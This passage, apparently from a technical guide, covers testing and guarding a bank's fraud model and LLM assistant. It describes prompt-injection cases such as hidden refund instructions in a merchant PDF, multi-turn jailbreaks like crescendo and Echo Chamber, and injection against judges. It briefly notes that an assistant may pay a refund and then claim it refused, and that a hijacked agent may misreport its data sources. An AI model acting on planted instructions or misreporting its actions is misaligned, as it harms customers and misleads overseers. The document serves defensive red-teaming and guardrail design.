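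Testing with the unrestricted attack could reverse the result. If that attack evades the hardened model 400 times and the old one 850 times, and one thief in ten still searches, the hardened model comes out slightly ahead, 820 to 815. The bank would then accept a worse model because of an attack that no thief can carry out.

Attacks can show that a model is weak but can't usually prove that it is strong. Randomised smoothing offers a proof for a limited set of changes. The developers add random noise to many copies of an input, run the model on each copy, and take the most common answer. If one answer wins by a wide margin, a small change to the input can't overturn it. For a normal distribution of noise with standard deviation σ, the guaranteed distance is:

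R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here p is a cautious estimate of how often the winning answer appears, and Φ⁻¹ converts that probability into a number of standard deviations. If σ is 0.25 and p is 90%, R is 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32, so no change to the input smaller than 0.32 in L2 distance can alter the answer. Because p is estimated from a sample, the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong, which the developers choose in advance.

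A smoothed model's certified accuracy at a given distance is the share of inputs that it gets right with a guarantee at that distance. Its robust accuracy there should be at least this high, and can't be higher than its accuracy under attack. If these two bounds are close, testers know the robust accuracy fairly precisely. Adding more noise extends the guaranteed distances but makes the model less accurate, and some inputs get no guarantee.

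Smoothing is a poor match for the bank because it needs hundreds or thousands of scores for each payment, and adding noise to a type of shop makes no sense. Its guarantee would also cover only changes up to a certain size, and thieves have no reason to stay within that limit. The bank learns more by checking all 1,200 versions of a payment. Formal verification uses logical reasoning to prove what a network will do, but it is difficult to apply to large networks.

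### Toolkits in 2026

OWASP reviews open-source toolkits for predictive models, but its popularity figures date from 2024 and some other details are out of date. For example, it lists MXNet among the frameworks that the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) supports, but ART dropped MXNet in version 1.20.0, according to NewReleases' *github Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox 1.20.0*. The projects' own pages and Ecosyste.ms, a site that tracks open-source software, are better guides to recent activity.

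| Toolkit | Types of data | Attacks | Maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ART | Images, tables, audio, video | Evasion, poisoning, extraction, inference | Version 1.20.1 came out in July 2025 |
| Foolbox | Images | Evasion | No commits in the year to June 2026; the last release was over two years old |
| TextAttack | Text | Evasion | Version 0.3.11 came out in August 2026 |
| Armory | Images | Evasion | The last release on record is from June 2024 |
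| Counterfit | Text, images, tables | Evasion, extraction, inference | The last code change on record is from October 2023 |

ART is the natural choice for the fraud model. LF AI & Data's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) v1.20* lists support for tabular data and for XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost, three popular libraries for tree-based models. ART also has by far the widest range, with more than 55 attacks and 30 defences according to Cankurt's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART)*. However, development has slowed. On 9 June 2026, OpenTrain's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* showed that the code had not been updated for 180 days.

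Two of the other toolkits depend heavily on existing ones. Armory, which Two Six Technologies developed for DARPA's programme, compares a model's results on normal inputs, on attacked inputs, and with a defence in place. It takes its attacks from ART, and Ecosyste.ms' *armory-library* shows that it requires version 1.15.1, which is several releases old. Microsoft's *Counterfit* lets users run several attack libraries through one set of commands. It is useful for learning because it includes a sample credit-fraud model and instructions for attacking it with HopSkipJump, but the installation steps still use Python 3.8, which no longer receives security fixes.

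TextAttack has the most recent release of the five. The bank could use it on the assistant's input guardrail, which is a text classifier. No toolkit lists the changes a card thief can make, so the bank's testers have to write that list themselves. OWASP also points out that the tools mostly contain published attacks, and a model that resists all of them may still be vulnerable to a new one.

The testing software also needs a security check. NVD's *CVE-2026-31229 Detail* (2026), published in May 2026 in the US vulnerability database, describes a flaw in ART up to version 1.20.1. It affects the component for Kubeflow, a system for running machine-learning pipelines. An attacker who plants a malicious model file where the pipeline will load it can run any code on the machine. releasealert.dev's *Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox* lists this and two similar flaws in the same component,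 each with a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. Before using ART, the bank should check for a fixed release. It should also run the tests on an isolated machine with no access to live payment systems, and load model files only from sources it trusts.

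## Attacking LLM applications to find their weaknesses

The bank's testers could score every version of a payment that a thief might try, because a thief controls only a few details. But nobody can list every message a customer might type to the assistant, or every file a merchant might upload, so a red team can only try a sample of attacks. It also needs a judge, a model or rule that decides whether each attack succeeded. A low success rate may reflect weak attacks or a poor judge rather than a secure assistant.

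### Building and running the attack set

OWASP's test for prompt injection starts from a base set of known attacks, which testers take from a public collection or a tool. They check that the set covers the main classes, including attempts to override the operator's instructions, customer text made to look as if it came from the bank, and requests hidden in an encoding or in invisible characters. They then set aside any attack whose success the bank would accept, such as getting the assistant to write a rude poem, but keep it in case the bank's view changes.

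Tailoring the attacks takes the most thought. Public collections mostly target a generic chatbot, which can do little harm beyond producing bad text, but the bank's assistant can pay out money. The testers therefore rewrite the attacks to target the refund and email tools and the data the assistant can reach. They also check whether the assistant will make promises the bank might have to keep, such as an offer to waive a fee. OWASP gives the similar example of a car dealer's chatbot that quotes a price.

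Each attack gets its own judge. For a refund attack, the judge can search the payment log for a refund to the wrong account. This is more reliable than reading the reply, because an assistant can pay a refund and then say it refused. Loose rules cause false alarms. One OWASP example checks for a leaked phone number by looking for any series of digits, which at a bank would flag every reply containing a balance. Testers could instead plant an invented phone number in the test data and search for that exact number. Harmful advice has no fixed pattern, so an LLM or a person has to judge it.

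The testers send their attacks through the entry point that customers use, so that the same filters apply. OWASP also wants the model version, prompts, tools, permissions and configuration to match production. The bank can meet this condition by testing a full copy of the system, filled with invented accounts. To test indirect injection, it may need a special interface that feeds in text by the same route as an uploaded file. The testers then reword or encode the attacks that failed, and run every attack several times.

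An application doesn't necessarily fail the test when an attack technically succeeds. OWASP asks testers to consider both how harmful the attack is and how likely it is. They should assume attackers know every attack in the set, so anything a customer can type counts as likely. The likelihood of an indirect attack depends on whether someone could get the text into the bank's data unnoticed. For dangerous advice, testers also consider how easily the user could have found it elsewhere.

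Alerts can also affect whether a risk is acceptable. If the bank sends refunds the next morning and a guardrail flags a bad one at midnight, staff have time to cancel it, and the bank might accept the remaining risk. An email containing a customer's account history is sent immediately, so an alert would come too late.

### Documents, conversations and tools

A standard set of single prompts misses much of what can go wrong in the assistant, so OWASP describes further tests for retrieval and agents.

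To test retrieval, the testers upload a file with planted instructions and first confirm that the document search returns it, since otherwise they can't learn how the assistant would treat it. They plant instructions in files that should rank low as well as in obvious matches, because search systems sometimes return unexpected passages. They also forge labels, for example by listing the bank's compliance department as the author of a merchant's file, to find out whether the assistant then trusts the file more.

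Another retrieval test checks whether deleting a document also removes its copies from the search index and caches. In the earlier example, 2,000 customers asked about the malicious merchant before anyone noticed. If the bank deleted the PDF but a copy survived, the refunds would continue. Attackers can also target the index itself. It usually stores text as embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and OWASP has testers try to rebuild the original text from them. If they succeed, the index needs the same protection as the customer files.

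Attacks spread over a conversation need their own tests. In a crescendo attack, the tester begins with a harmless request and moves towards the forbidden one in small steps. OWASP warns that a restriction that holds on the first turn may fail by the tenth. NeuralTrust (2026), a security company, describes its own related technique, Echo Chamber, which gets a model to refer back to its earlier replies until its safety filters weaken. The judge has to read the whole conversation, since each message may look innocent by itself. If the assistant keeps a memory between sessions, the testers also start a new session to check whether a planted instruction is still in effect.

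The most useful agent test may be to bypass the LLM and send handwritten tool calls straight to the gateway, the ordinary software that checks each of the assistant's calls before passing it on. Testers might request a refund above the limit, a refund on another customer's purchase, or a refund that has already been issued. The gateway should reject all three.

Suppose the bank's $500 refund limit (an illustrative figure) exists only as a sentence in the system prompt. The assistant might stay within the limit in 2,000 attack attempts, and the red team would report no failures. But a direct call for a $5,000 refund would still go through, as would any refund over the limit requested through an injection that made the model ignore the sentence. According to OWASP, a control written only into a system prompt is not enforced against injection.

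The agent tests also cover system faults and the staff who approve the agent's actions. Testers can fill the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, and check whether it still follows the operator's instructions. They can make the refund tool return an error after it has paid, to see whether the assistant pays again. If staff approve large refunds, testers can add false urgency to a request or put one bad refund among fifty ordinary ones, because an approver who catches bad refunds in a quiet test may miss them when tired.

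### garak, PyRIT and promptfoo

Three open-source tools automate parts of this work. Each sends attacks and scores the results, but they suit different jobs.

The garak scanner consists of replaceable parts. A generator connects to the target, probes supply the attacks, and detectors check the replies. A harness runs the probes and detectors, and an evaluator turns the detectors' results into scores. Derczynski and colleagues list web endpoints among the supported targets, so the bank can scan the whole assistant as well as the model inside it. By May 2026, garak was at version 0.15.0 and had more than 50 probe modules, according to Cankurt's review. That version added a probe that attacks over several turns and another that tests an agent's tools.

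Garak suits a quick, broad scan of a model the bank is considering adopting. *Red team your AI model with garak* (Aracan, 2026) presents it this way, for a team that has just built an internal chatbot and wants a first test on hardware it already owns. But garak's stock probes were not written for the bank's refund rules, and scanning the model alone does not test the guardrails and tools.

PyRIT is a Python library from Microsoft for building custom attacks. Converters reword or encode a prompt, a target object delivers it, and scorers evaluate the answer. A tester can add an attacking LLM that reads each reply and writes the next message until a scorer marks the goal as met or the turns run out. PyRIT also records the exchanges for later review. Microsoft built it for its own red team, which had more products than it could test by hand. The bank could use it to pursue its 60 attack goals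 for up to 15 turns each, if someone on the team can program.

Promptfoo users do most of the work in a configuration file, where they describe the application and select plugins, each of which generates attacks for one kind of risk. Strategies then change how the attacks are worded or delivered, and graders judge the results. Sauter, a solutions architect whose guide promptfoo publishes, explains that users can also define their own graders. Developers can review the configuration file along with the rest of the code, so promptfoo is a good choice for tests the bank wants to rerun after every change. The bank should read the licence before using promptfoo, because OWASP's review found that most of the code was open source but the red-teaming directory had a proprietary licence, and OpenAI has since bought the project.

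OWASP's reviews of these tools are as dated as its reviews of the predictive toolkits, so the bank should again rely on each project's release page. It should also record the tool's version with every result, because a new set of probes can change an assistant's score even when the assistant is the same.

### What people find that scanners miss

A scanner runs attacks that somebody has already written or described, while a person can notice that two harmless features are dangerous together. Suppose a bank's assistant lets customers change their email address in the chat and emails statements on request. Each feature passes its own test, but someone who gets into a customer's chat session can change the address to their own and then request the statements. No general set of probes would include that sequence, because it depends on how the bank built its assistant.

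Judging harm also requires people. A fraud investigator can tell whether the assistant's answer about money laundering describes a workable method or something from a textbook. A native speaker may notice that the assistant refuses a request in English but gives helpful advice in another language.

OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026), published on 20 October, divides red teaming into eight phases: planning, reconnaissance, attack surface mapping, exploitation, persistence, impact assessment, reporting and remediation. Scanners mostly do exploitation. NeuralTrust, which contributed to the manual, gave more detail in its summary of the July draft. During reconnaissance, testers may work out which family of models an application uses from the way it refuses requests. During persistence, they check whether an attack can outlast the chat by corrupting the agent's memory or tools.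 At the end, they pair every confirmed attack with a way of detecting it.

LLMs can do some of the human work of attacking applications. OWASP's *LLM Exploit Generation Guide 2.0* (2026) compared people guiding an AI with autonomous AI agents, both against live cybersecurity targets. Both approaches reduced the expertise an attack required but still needed some. The autonomous agents were often noisy and repetitive, whereas guided attacks could be quieter. These were tests of ordinary hacking, so they are only indirect evidence about chat assistants, but they suggest that a bank relying only on automated attackers will learn less about quiet attacks.

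A sensible division is for people to look for new kinds of failure and for tools to repeat and vary what they find.

### What an attack success rate measures

The attack success rate can be the share of attempts that succeed or the share of goals that an attacker reaches at least once, and the two can differ widely. The bank's coverage statement called for 400 attack prompts, each run five times, for 2,000 attempts. Suppose 40 attempts, or 2%, succeed. If the successes come from 40 different prompts, 10% of the prompts worked at least once. If they come from eight prompts that worked all five times, only 2% did. The second case is easier to fix, but until then, anyone who learns one of those eight prompts can rely on it.

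The rate also depends on how good the attacks are. NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (17 January 2025) measures this most clearly. Agent hijacking is indirect prompt injection that makes an agent carry out the attacker's task. The study used AgentDojo, an open-source test framework from ETH Zurich that simulates four settings: an office workspace, travel booking, Slack and banking. In each scenario, the agent receives a legitimate task and encounters data containing malicious instructions. The hijacking succeeds if the agent completes the malicious task.

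The agent ran on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the models most resistant to AgentDojo's existing attacks. NIST's staff and the UK AI Security Institute wrote new attacks for this model using a random subset of the workspace tasks, then tested them on workspace tasks they had held back. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time and the strongest new one 81%. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, although the testers had not designed them for those.

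The model was the same in both measurements, so the difference came from the attacks. A supplier who had run only the published set could have honestly reported 11%. The study tested one model, now old, in a simulation, so its 81% doesn't predict how the bank's assistant would perform. The difference is still a good reason to ask any supplier who wrote its test attacks, and whether they wrote them with the bank's assistant in mind.

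An average success rate can also hide the failures that matter most. NIST tested five malicious tasks, which succeeded 57% of the time on average. One was to send a harmless email to a stranger, and another was to download and run a malicious script. The script task had a high success rate and would do great damage, since it could enable many other attacks. The bank should therefore report refund theft separately from other failures, such as leaks of the system prompt.

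NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a later public competition that tested many more models. Over 400 people made more than 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models, and every model was hijacked at least once. Attacks that beat the more resistant models tended to work on the weaker ones too, but the reverse was not true, so a red team with little time should start with attacks that have beaten a resistant model.

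### Repeated attempts

Someone who can try again for free has a better chance than the rate per attempt suggests. If each attempt has a 2% chance and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 50 is:

1 − (1 − 0.02)⁵⁰ = 1 − 0.364 = 63.6%

A 2% attack success rate might look acceptable in a report, but it gives an attacker about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in about 50 independent attempts. In an indirect attack, customers make the attempts without knowing it. At the same rate, the 2,000 customers who asked about the malicious merchant would trigger about 40 wrongful refunds.

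Real attempts are rarely independent, because some attacks fail every time and others nearly always work. When NIST repeated its five tasks 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. Independent attempts with a 57% chance each would have brought the rate to almost 100%, so some attacks must have kept failing. The formula is therefore a warning about small rates, and the bank still has to run the repeats to get a figure for its own assistant. NeuralTrust lists pass@k among the manual's measures. Here it would be the share of goals an attacker reaches in at least one of k attempts, and a report that gives it has to state k.

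### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

Suppose an LLM judges the bank's 2,000 attempts and flags 160 of them, or 8%, as successful attacks. The judge makes mistakes. When people checked a sample, it had caught 90% of the real successes and wrongly flagged 3% of the failures. If t is the true success rate, the judge's flags come from two groups:

0.08 = 0.90 × t + 0.03 × (1 − t)

Solving for t gives:

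t = (0.08 − 0.03) / (0.90 − 0.03) = 5.7%

The table shows the same calculation as numbers of attempts, rounded to whole ones.

| | Judge flags | Judge doesn't flag | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Attack succeeded | 103 | 12 | 115 |
| Attack failed | 57 | 1,828 | 1,885 |
| Total | 160 | 1,840 | 2,000 |

More than a third of the flags are wrong, even though the judge wrongly flags only 3% of failures. This is because failures far outnumber successes, the same kind of imbalance that lowers the guardrail's precision. The correction estimates the success rate but doesn't identify the real successes, so somebody still has to read the 160 flagged attempts before the developers start fixing things. The 12 missed successes are harder to find because they make up only about one in every 150 unflagged attempts.

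When few attacks succeed, the corrected success rate depends heavily on the estimate that the judge wrongly flags 3% of failed attempts. If that estimate came from people checking 200 failed attempts and finding six wrongly flagged, the true share could plausibly be between 1.4% and 6.4%. The corrected success rate would then be 7.4% at the low end of that range and 1.9% at the high end. If the judge flagged only 2% of attempts, the formula would give a negative rate, which would mean that the 3% was too high for this set of attacks or that the difference was due to chance.

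Reviewers should label a sample of attack attempts, including some the LLM judge didn't flag, without seeing the judge's verdicts. They need a new sample when the attacks change, because a judge that works well on plain English may miss a harmful answer that is encoded. Prompt injection can also manipulate the judge, because its input includes the attacker's text. Where a payment log shows whether an attack succeeded, the bank should use the log.

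### Agents connected to business software

*AgentRedBench* (Dingeto and Leeney, 2026) tests agents in a situation close to the bank's. The benchmark, published in June, covers 24 services that companies connect to agents, including Gmail, Slack and Salesforce. An honest user makes a legitimate request, and the attacker can only plant text in something the agent will read, such as an email or a customer record.

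Each of the 215 scenarios runs in four steps. An attacking LLM writes the planted text, using the service's data format and the type of attack. The software inserts the text into a simulated copy of the service. The target agent then carries out the user's request, and a judge compares its actions with written criteria for success. If the attack fails, the attacking LLM reads the judge's explanation and tries again, with a limit of five attempts per scenario. Claude Haiku 4.5 served as both attacker and judge.

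The attacks exploit details that the user left open instead of using crude commands. In one type, the agent passes on an attacker's link in its summary. In another, the user asks for a reply without naming the recipient, and the planted text supplies an address. The attacker can also change the message's content instead of its recipient. Attacks that required the agent to break an explicit limit in the user's request, such as an instruction to update only one field, succeeded at most 2% of the time on every model.

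Customers seldom write such limits, so the bank shouldn't depend on them. Dingeto and Leeney recommend restricting replies to the original sender instead of letting the agent choose an address from the text. For refunds, the bank can similarly have the gateway take the account from the payment record.

Without a guardrail, the attacks succeeded in 32% of scenarios against Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most resistant of the eight models. The three GPT-5.4 models ranged from 64% to 73%, Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 79.5%, and the three Gemini models ranged from 79% to 81%. Each maker now has a newer model. In a separate set of 50 scenarios, where text planted in one service had to cause an action in another, 34 attacks succeeded against Haiku.

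These rates are higher than a random set of scenarios would give, because Dingeto and Leeney started with 1,731 candidates and kept only those in which an attack had already worked at least partly on Haiku. This selection also biases the ranking of the models, which they treat as the main result, against Haiku. That makes it hard to establish their claim that the gap between Sonnet and Haiku comes mainly from safety training.

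The counting rules matter less, but they need to be clear. A partial success counts as a success. When the attacking LLM failed to produce a usable attack, the paper excludes the scenario from the total in one place and counts it as a failed attack in another. Sonnet had 14 such scenarios. Its 32% success rate is 69 successes in 215 scenarios, and without the 14 it would be 34%.

An experiment on 96 of the scenarios, with Haiku as the target, separated the effect of repeating an attack from that of adapting it. A single attempt succeeded in 55% of scenarios. Repeating the same text up to three times raised this to 69%, well short of the 91% that independent attempts would have given. Letting the attacker rewrite the text after each failure raised it to 77%. The gain from rewriting over repetition is uncertain, because its 95% interval runs from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 21.

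The paper also checks its judge, Haiku, by having GPT-5.4 judge 178 of the attempts again. The two models agreed on 92% of them about whether the attack had done any harm. If GPT-5.4's verdicts were all correct, Haiku would have caught 89% of the harmful attempts and wrongly flagged about 4% of the others, close to the error rates in the bank's example. But GPT-5.4 makes mistakes too, and two models can make the same ones, so their agreement can't replace human labels.

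The bank can't run the 215 scenarios itself. Dingeto and Leeney keep them private so that they don't end up in training data, but will test submitted systems against them on request. They have released the code and the descriptions of the services, which the bank's testers could use to write scenarios around the bank's own refund and email tools.

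## Choosing and placing runtime guardrails

The red team won't find every way to misuse the assistant, and the developers won't be able to fix everything it does find. Guardrails have to deal with the attacks that remain. A guardrail's position determines what information it receives and whether it can still prevent the harm.

### One request from question to reply

A customer logs in, writes that a bicycle shop charged her $150 twice, and asks for one payment back. The shop has uploaded the PDF from the earlier example, which contains hidden instructions to issue a refund and send an email to an outside address.

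A check on the customer's message can block a jailbreak, or mask a card number before the LLM receives it. This message is harmless, so it passes, and the check can't catch the PDF because the assistant hasn't retrieved it yet.

The document search then returns a few passages, including the hidden text. A check on retrieved text can drop a passage or remove part of it. But legitimate documents also contain instructions. A returns policy might tell customers to email their receipt to the shop, and if a guardrail removed every such sentence, the assistant could not answer questions about returns.

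Next, the application combines the operator's instructions, the question and the passages into one prompt. Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification* defines eight points for checks, including one just before the model call and one just after it. Checking the whole prompt before the call can catch an attack split between the PDF and the merchant's name on a payment record. Checking the model's answer afterwards can stop a proposed action, although the answer alone doesn't reliably show whether the action came from the customer's request or from the PDF.

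Suppose the LLM proposes a $150 refund and an email to the outside address. A guardrail on tool calls receives each tool's name and arguments, such as the amount or the recipient, which are much easier to check than free text. It can block the email because the address doesn't belong to the customer. But the refund call looks the same whoever prompted it. A tool's result goes back to the LLM and can also contain strangers' text, so it needs the same check as a retrieved passage.

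A check on the reply can mask another customer's account number or withhold dangerous advice, but it can't recall an email that has already been sent. It can also help improve the input check. *GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which, when the reply check catches a jailbreak that the input check missed, the software saves the prompt as a known attack for next time.

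Some companies check only the requests sent to an agent and its final replies. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail of this kind that Uber uses on customer-facing agents. It does not check the steps in between, and its tests leave out indirect prompt injection. That coverage may suit an assistant that only answers questions, but the bank's assistant can pay out money, so it also needs a check on tool calls.

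### How each type works

Pattern rules look for fixed sequences of characters, such as the 16 digits of a card number. Format checks apply fixed rules to tool calls. NVIDIA's *Tool Calling* describes one that blocks calls to tools the developers haven't declared and calls whose arguments don't fit the declared format. Both kinds of check are fast and return the same result for the same input. However, rewording can defeat a pattern rule, and a format check accepts a correctly formatted request to refund the wrong person's purchase. NVIDIA's check on tool results covers only their structure, so instructions hidden in a correctly structured result would pass.

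Trained classifiers score text much as the fraud model scores payments. The one that Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues (2026), in *Reflex-Guard*, built for prompts works in three steps:

1. Pattern rules find encoded text and decode it, because encoded attacks otherwise look much like harmless prompts to the model.
2. A small language model turns the prompt into 384 numbers that represent its meaning.
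3. A simple classifier converts those numbers into a probability that the prompt is harmful.

The default threshold is 0.25, but blocking attacks that wrap a harmful request in a harmless template required lowering it to 0.03, which also blocks more honest customers.

Most public classifiers were trained on chat messages, which differ from the emails and customer records that agents read. Dingeto and Leeney therefore trained AgentRedGuard on tool results, using 660 examples with attacks and 3,070 without. They chose a small model because the attacks in their benchmark shared surface features, such as fake audit-log labels. An attacker who avoids those features may be more likely to evade detection. The model also takes at most 512 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time, so the bank would have to split a long PDF into pieces, and an instruction might be split between two of them.

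An LLM judge checks whether a text complies with a written policy. It can consider context, for example by distinguishing a customer who asks why the bank checks for money laundering from one who asks how to avoid the checks. But it is slow, and an attacker can try prompt injection on the judge too. Pal and colleagues add that the policy becomes outdated whenever developers change the agent's tools or prompts.

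Uber's guardrail replaces the long policy with two lists that describe what the agent should and shouldn't handle. An LLM drafts the list of permitted requests by analysing the agent's code and tools. Pal and colleagues considered using only that list, but it would have turned away too many customers because nobody can foresee every legitimate request. A list of forbidden requests alone would miss new attacks. People still have to settle any overlaps between the two lists.

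Programmable rails organise these checks into a sequence. NVIDIA's open-source toolkit NeMo Guardrails is a leading example. NVIDIA's *Guardrails Configuration* shows how developers list checks for inputs, retrieved text, conversation flow, tools and outputs in one file. The conversation rails can match a customer's message to a standard form, such as "ask for refund", then choose the next step, such as asking for the purchase date. This keeps routine conversations predictable but can frustrate a customer whose problem doesn't fit the script. NeMo is mostly a framework, so its protection depends on the checks developers put in it. Red Hat's *Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails* describes a version that runs as a separate service, which the bank could use to check a retrieved passage without generating a reply.

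Permission checks are ordinary code that decides whether a tool call may run. They don't examine the wording of the conversation at all.

### A refund rule written as code

Policy as code means writing permission rules in a file that software can apply automatically. Developers can review the file, test it and keep its history as they do with other code. The bank's refund rule might look like this, with an illustrative limit of $500:

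```
permit refund when
    session.customer_verified
    and payment.customer == session.customer
    and refund.account == payment.account
    and refund.amount > 0
    and payment.already_refunded + refund.amount <= payment.amount
    and (refund.amount <= 500
         or staff_approval matches this payment and amount)
```

Only the values that begin with "refund" come from the LLM. The session values come from the login system, and the payment and approval values come from the bank's records. Hidden text in a PDF can therefore change what the assistant requests, but not the values that the gateway checks the request against. The approval has to come from a separate system because, if it were an argument of the tool call, the LLM could fill in "approved" itself.

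Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells a service for rules of this kind. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) describes a gateway that checks each tool call against rules kept outside the agent's code. The rules are written in Cedar, an open-source language, and each one specifies who may use which tool, through which gateway and under what conditions.

Small errors in these rules are easy to make. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* limits refunds to "$500 or less" in its written requirement, but its example code permits only amounts below 500, so it would reject a refund of exactly $500. The bank should test $499.99, $500.00 and $500.01. AWS also lets teams write rules in ordinary English and converts them to Cedar, which makes these tests more important.

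*VIGIL* (2026) similarly uses an LLM to translate written rules into logic, and a conventional program then checks the agent's actions against them. The check takes 0.27 seconds. The whole process takes 4.38 seconds, most of it spent on the translation, which the system can store and reuse. If the translation is wrong, the program will enforce the wrong rule.

A rule can only use the information that the gateway gives it. According to AWS, its Cedar rules can use only the tool call's input and the caller's identity. Such a rule can enforce the $500 limit, but it can't look up the original payment or add up earlier refunds. The bank would have to put those checks in the refund service. With Microsoft's approach, the application sends a full description of the session with each check, including earlier tool calls and approvals. This allows more detailed rules, but the application has to keep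 the description accurate.

### Estimating malice and limiting damage

Classifiers, LLM judges and rules about suspicious phrases all estimate whether a text is malicious. An attacker can keep rewording a prompt until the estimate is wrong. Permission checks limit which actions the system can take regardless of the prompt, so rewording doesn't bypass them, but they still allow harmful actions within those limits.

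In the earlier example of the merchant's PDF, the refund rule would permit all $300,000 of the refunds if each customer really had paid $150 and the money went back to the original card. The bank could add a cap of $3,000 a day in refunds for any one merchant, above which staff have to approve each refund. The attack would then cost $3,000, or 20 refunds, before a person looked at it, even if every classifier missed it. But when an honest shop closes suddenly and hundreds of customers ask for their money back, most will have to wait.

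Tighter limits usually make the assistant less useful. If it could email only the address on file, an injection couldn't make it send the account history to a stranger, but a customer couldn't have it send a statement to her accountant either. If it could only draft refunds for staff to issue, no prompt could make it pay anyone, but the bank would lose most of the benefit of automating refunds.

Limits on tools also don't prevent harm that consists only of words, such as advice on money laundering or a false promise to waive a fee. The bank needs classifiers and judges for those. For payments and emails, it should rely mainly on limits and use classifiers to reduce the number of attacks that reach the limits.

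### Keeping untrusted text away from tool decisions

Some designs try to stop a document from influencing which actions the agent takes. In *Agent-Sentry*, Sequeira, Iqbal and colleagues (2026) compare several of these designs with their own system, so they have an interest in finding fault with the others.

One design, CaMeL, uses two LLMs. The first plans the agent's steps from the user's message alone, and the agent is held to that plan. The second extracts information from untrusted documents but has no tools. For the customer who was charged twice, the plan might be to look up the two payments, compare them and refund one. The PDF could supply a false date or amount, but it couldn't add an email to the plan.

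CaMeL gives strong protection when the steps are predictable, but it fails when the next step depends on what the agent finds, such as when a customer asks the assistant to follow a shop's returns procedure. Sequeira and colleagues cite AgentDyn, a benchmark of such open-ended tasks, on which CaMeL completed none. They also consider its repeated LLM calls a substantial overhead.

Another design, FIDES, labels data by how confidential it is and how far the agent can trust it, and applies rules to the labels. The bank could label everything from a merchant as untrusted and block any email whose recipient came from that text. Microsoft's specification supports similar labels, and gives the example of an agent that can safely post a meeting summary to Slack until it reads a confidential document, when the same permission becomes risky. Labels require careful upkeep, because if the software marks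 everything the LLM writes after reading a PDF as untrusted, the assistant may be unable to use its tools for the rest of the conversation.

Agent-Sentry learns what is normal from an agent's past legitimate runs. It records where each argument of a tool call came from, and a classifier uses this record to allow, block or query the call. If the classifier is unsure, the system checks whether the values are familiar and come from trusted sources. An LLM judge decides the small share of cases that remain. Nobody has to write rules, but the system may block legitimate customer requests that it hasn't encountered before. In tests on two benchmarks, it stopped about one legitimate run in twenty.

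The agent itself records where values came from, so a hijacked agent might report this wrongly. Sequeira and colleagues say they don't fully trust the record on its own. Their system also ignores attacks that affect only the reply, such as a phishing link in a summary, so the bank would still need to check outputs.

### Responding to a flag or a fault

A guardrail can mask what it flags or ask for confirmation instead of blocking it. Masking works well for an account number in an otherwise useful reply. Confirmation suits actions that a customer can easily judge. Before the $150 refund, the bank's app could show the amount and the card and ask the customer to agree. The app should take these details from the tool call, because a hijacked LLM could describe one action and request another. Confirmation loses its value if the app asks so often that customers agree without reading.

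A new classifier can start by only logging what it would have blocked. Uber calls this shadow mode and uses it to find legitimate requests that are missing from the permitted list. Shadow mode would be a poor choice for the refund rule, which should block from the first day because the tool can already move money.

The bank also has to decide what happens when a guardrail crashes or gives no answer. A system that fails open lets the request through, and one that fails closed blocks it. If the input classifier went down for ten minutes, failing closed would block about 6,900 requests to stop about seven attacks. Failing open would let those attacks through, and an attacker who learned how to crash the classifier could send many more. As a compromise, the assistant could keep answering questions with its refund and email tools switched off.

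| Where | Guardrail | When it flags something | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's message | Classifier, then an LLM judge for doubtful cases | Refuse, or ask the customer to rephrase | Answer with refund and email tools off |
| Retrieved text and tool results | Classifier | Leave the passage out | Leave out text from outsiders |
| Refund call | Refund rule | Block, or ask staff to approve | Block |
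| Email call | Recipient must match the address on file | Block | Block |
| Reply | Pattern rules for account numbers; LLM judge for harmful advice | Mask the number or replace the reply | Withhold the reply |

Software can also fail open by accident. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for version 0.24.0 of NeMo Guardrails describe two such faults, both since fixed. In one, the software could treat an unreadable answer from the content-safety model as a pass. In the other, a checking service could return a pass when the requested checks could not run.

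A configuration mistake can have the same effect. NeMo's tool-call checks block a request if anything goes wrong while they run, but they work only on an experimental engine. If a developer mistypes the name of one of these checks, NeMo switches to its default engine, which runs none of them, and logs only a warning. Developers can change a setting so that NeMo refuses to start instead. The bank should also send a forbidden tool call after every deployment and confirm that the gateway blocks it.

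### Delay, cost and streaming

Recent papers report delays that vary widely by type of guardrail. The fastest is a pattern check in *Autonomous Topology Mutation* (2026). LLM-based guardrails are much slower. *StepGuard* (2026) checks each tool call and generates nearly 200 tokens every time. ProvenanceGuard, the system in *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026), averages 3.6 LLM calls per case. *AgentBouncer* (2026) uses an LLM to judge coding agents' requests to the operating system.

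| Guardrail | Added delay | Setting |
|---|---:|---|
| Pattern check, *Autonomous Topology Mutation* | 0.24 ms per call | Simulated LLM |
| Prompt classifier, Ahmed and colleagues | 37.6 ms per prompt | Runs locally |
| Tool-result classifier, Dingeto and Leeney | 39 ms (median) | Ordinary processor, no graphics chip |
| *StepGuard* | 600 ms per check; 2.5 s per task | Simulated office, travel and banking tasks |
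| ProvenanceGuard | 2.9–7.5 s per case | Depends on the LLM and how it runs |
| *AgentBouncer* | 48 s per task, on top of 60 s | Coding tasks with about eight judgements each |

The hardware and tasks differ too much for a precise ranking, but LLM judges are much slower than small classifiers. A few extra seconds hardly matter for a coding agent that works for several minutes, but a customer waiting in a chat window would notice them.

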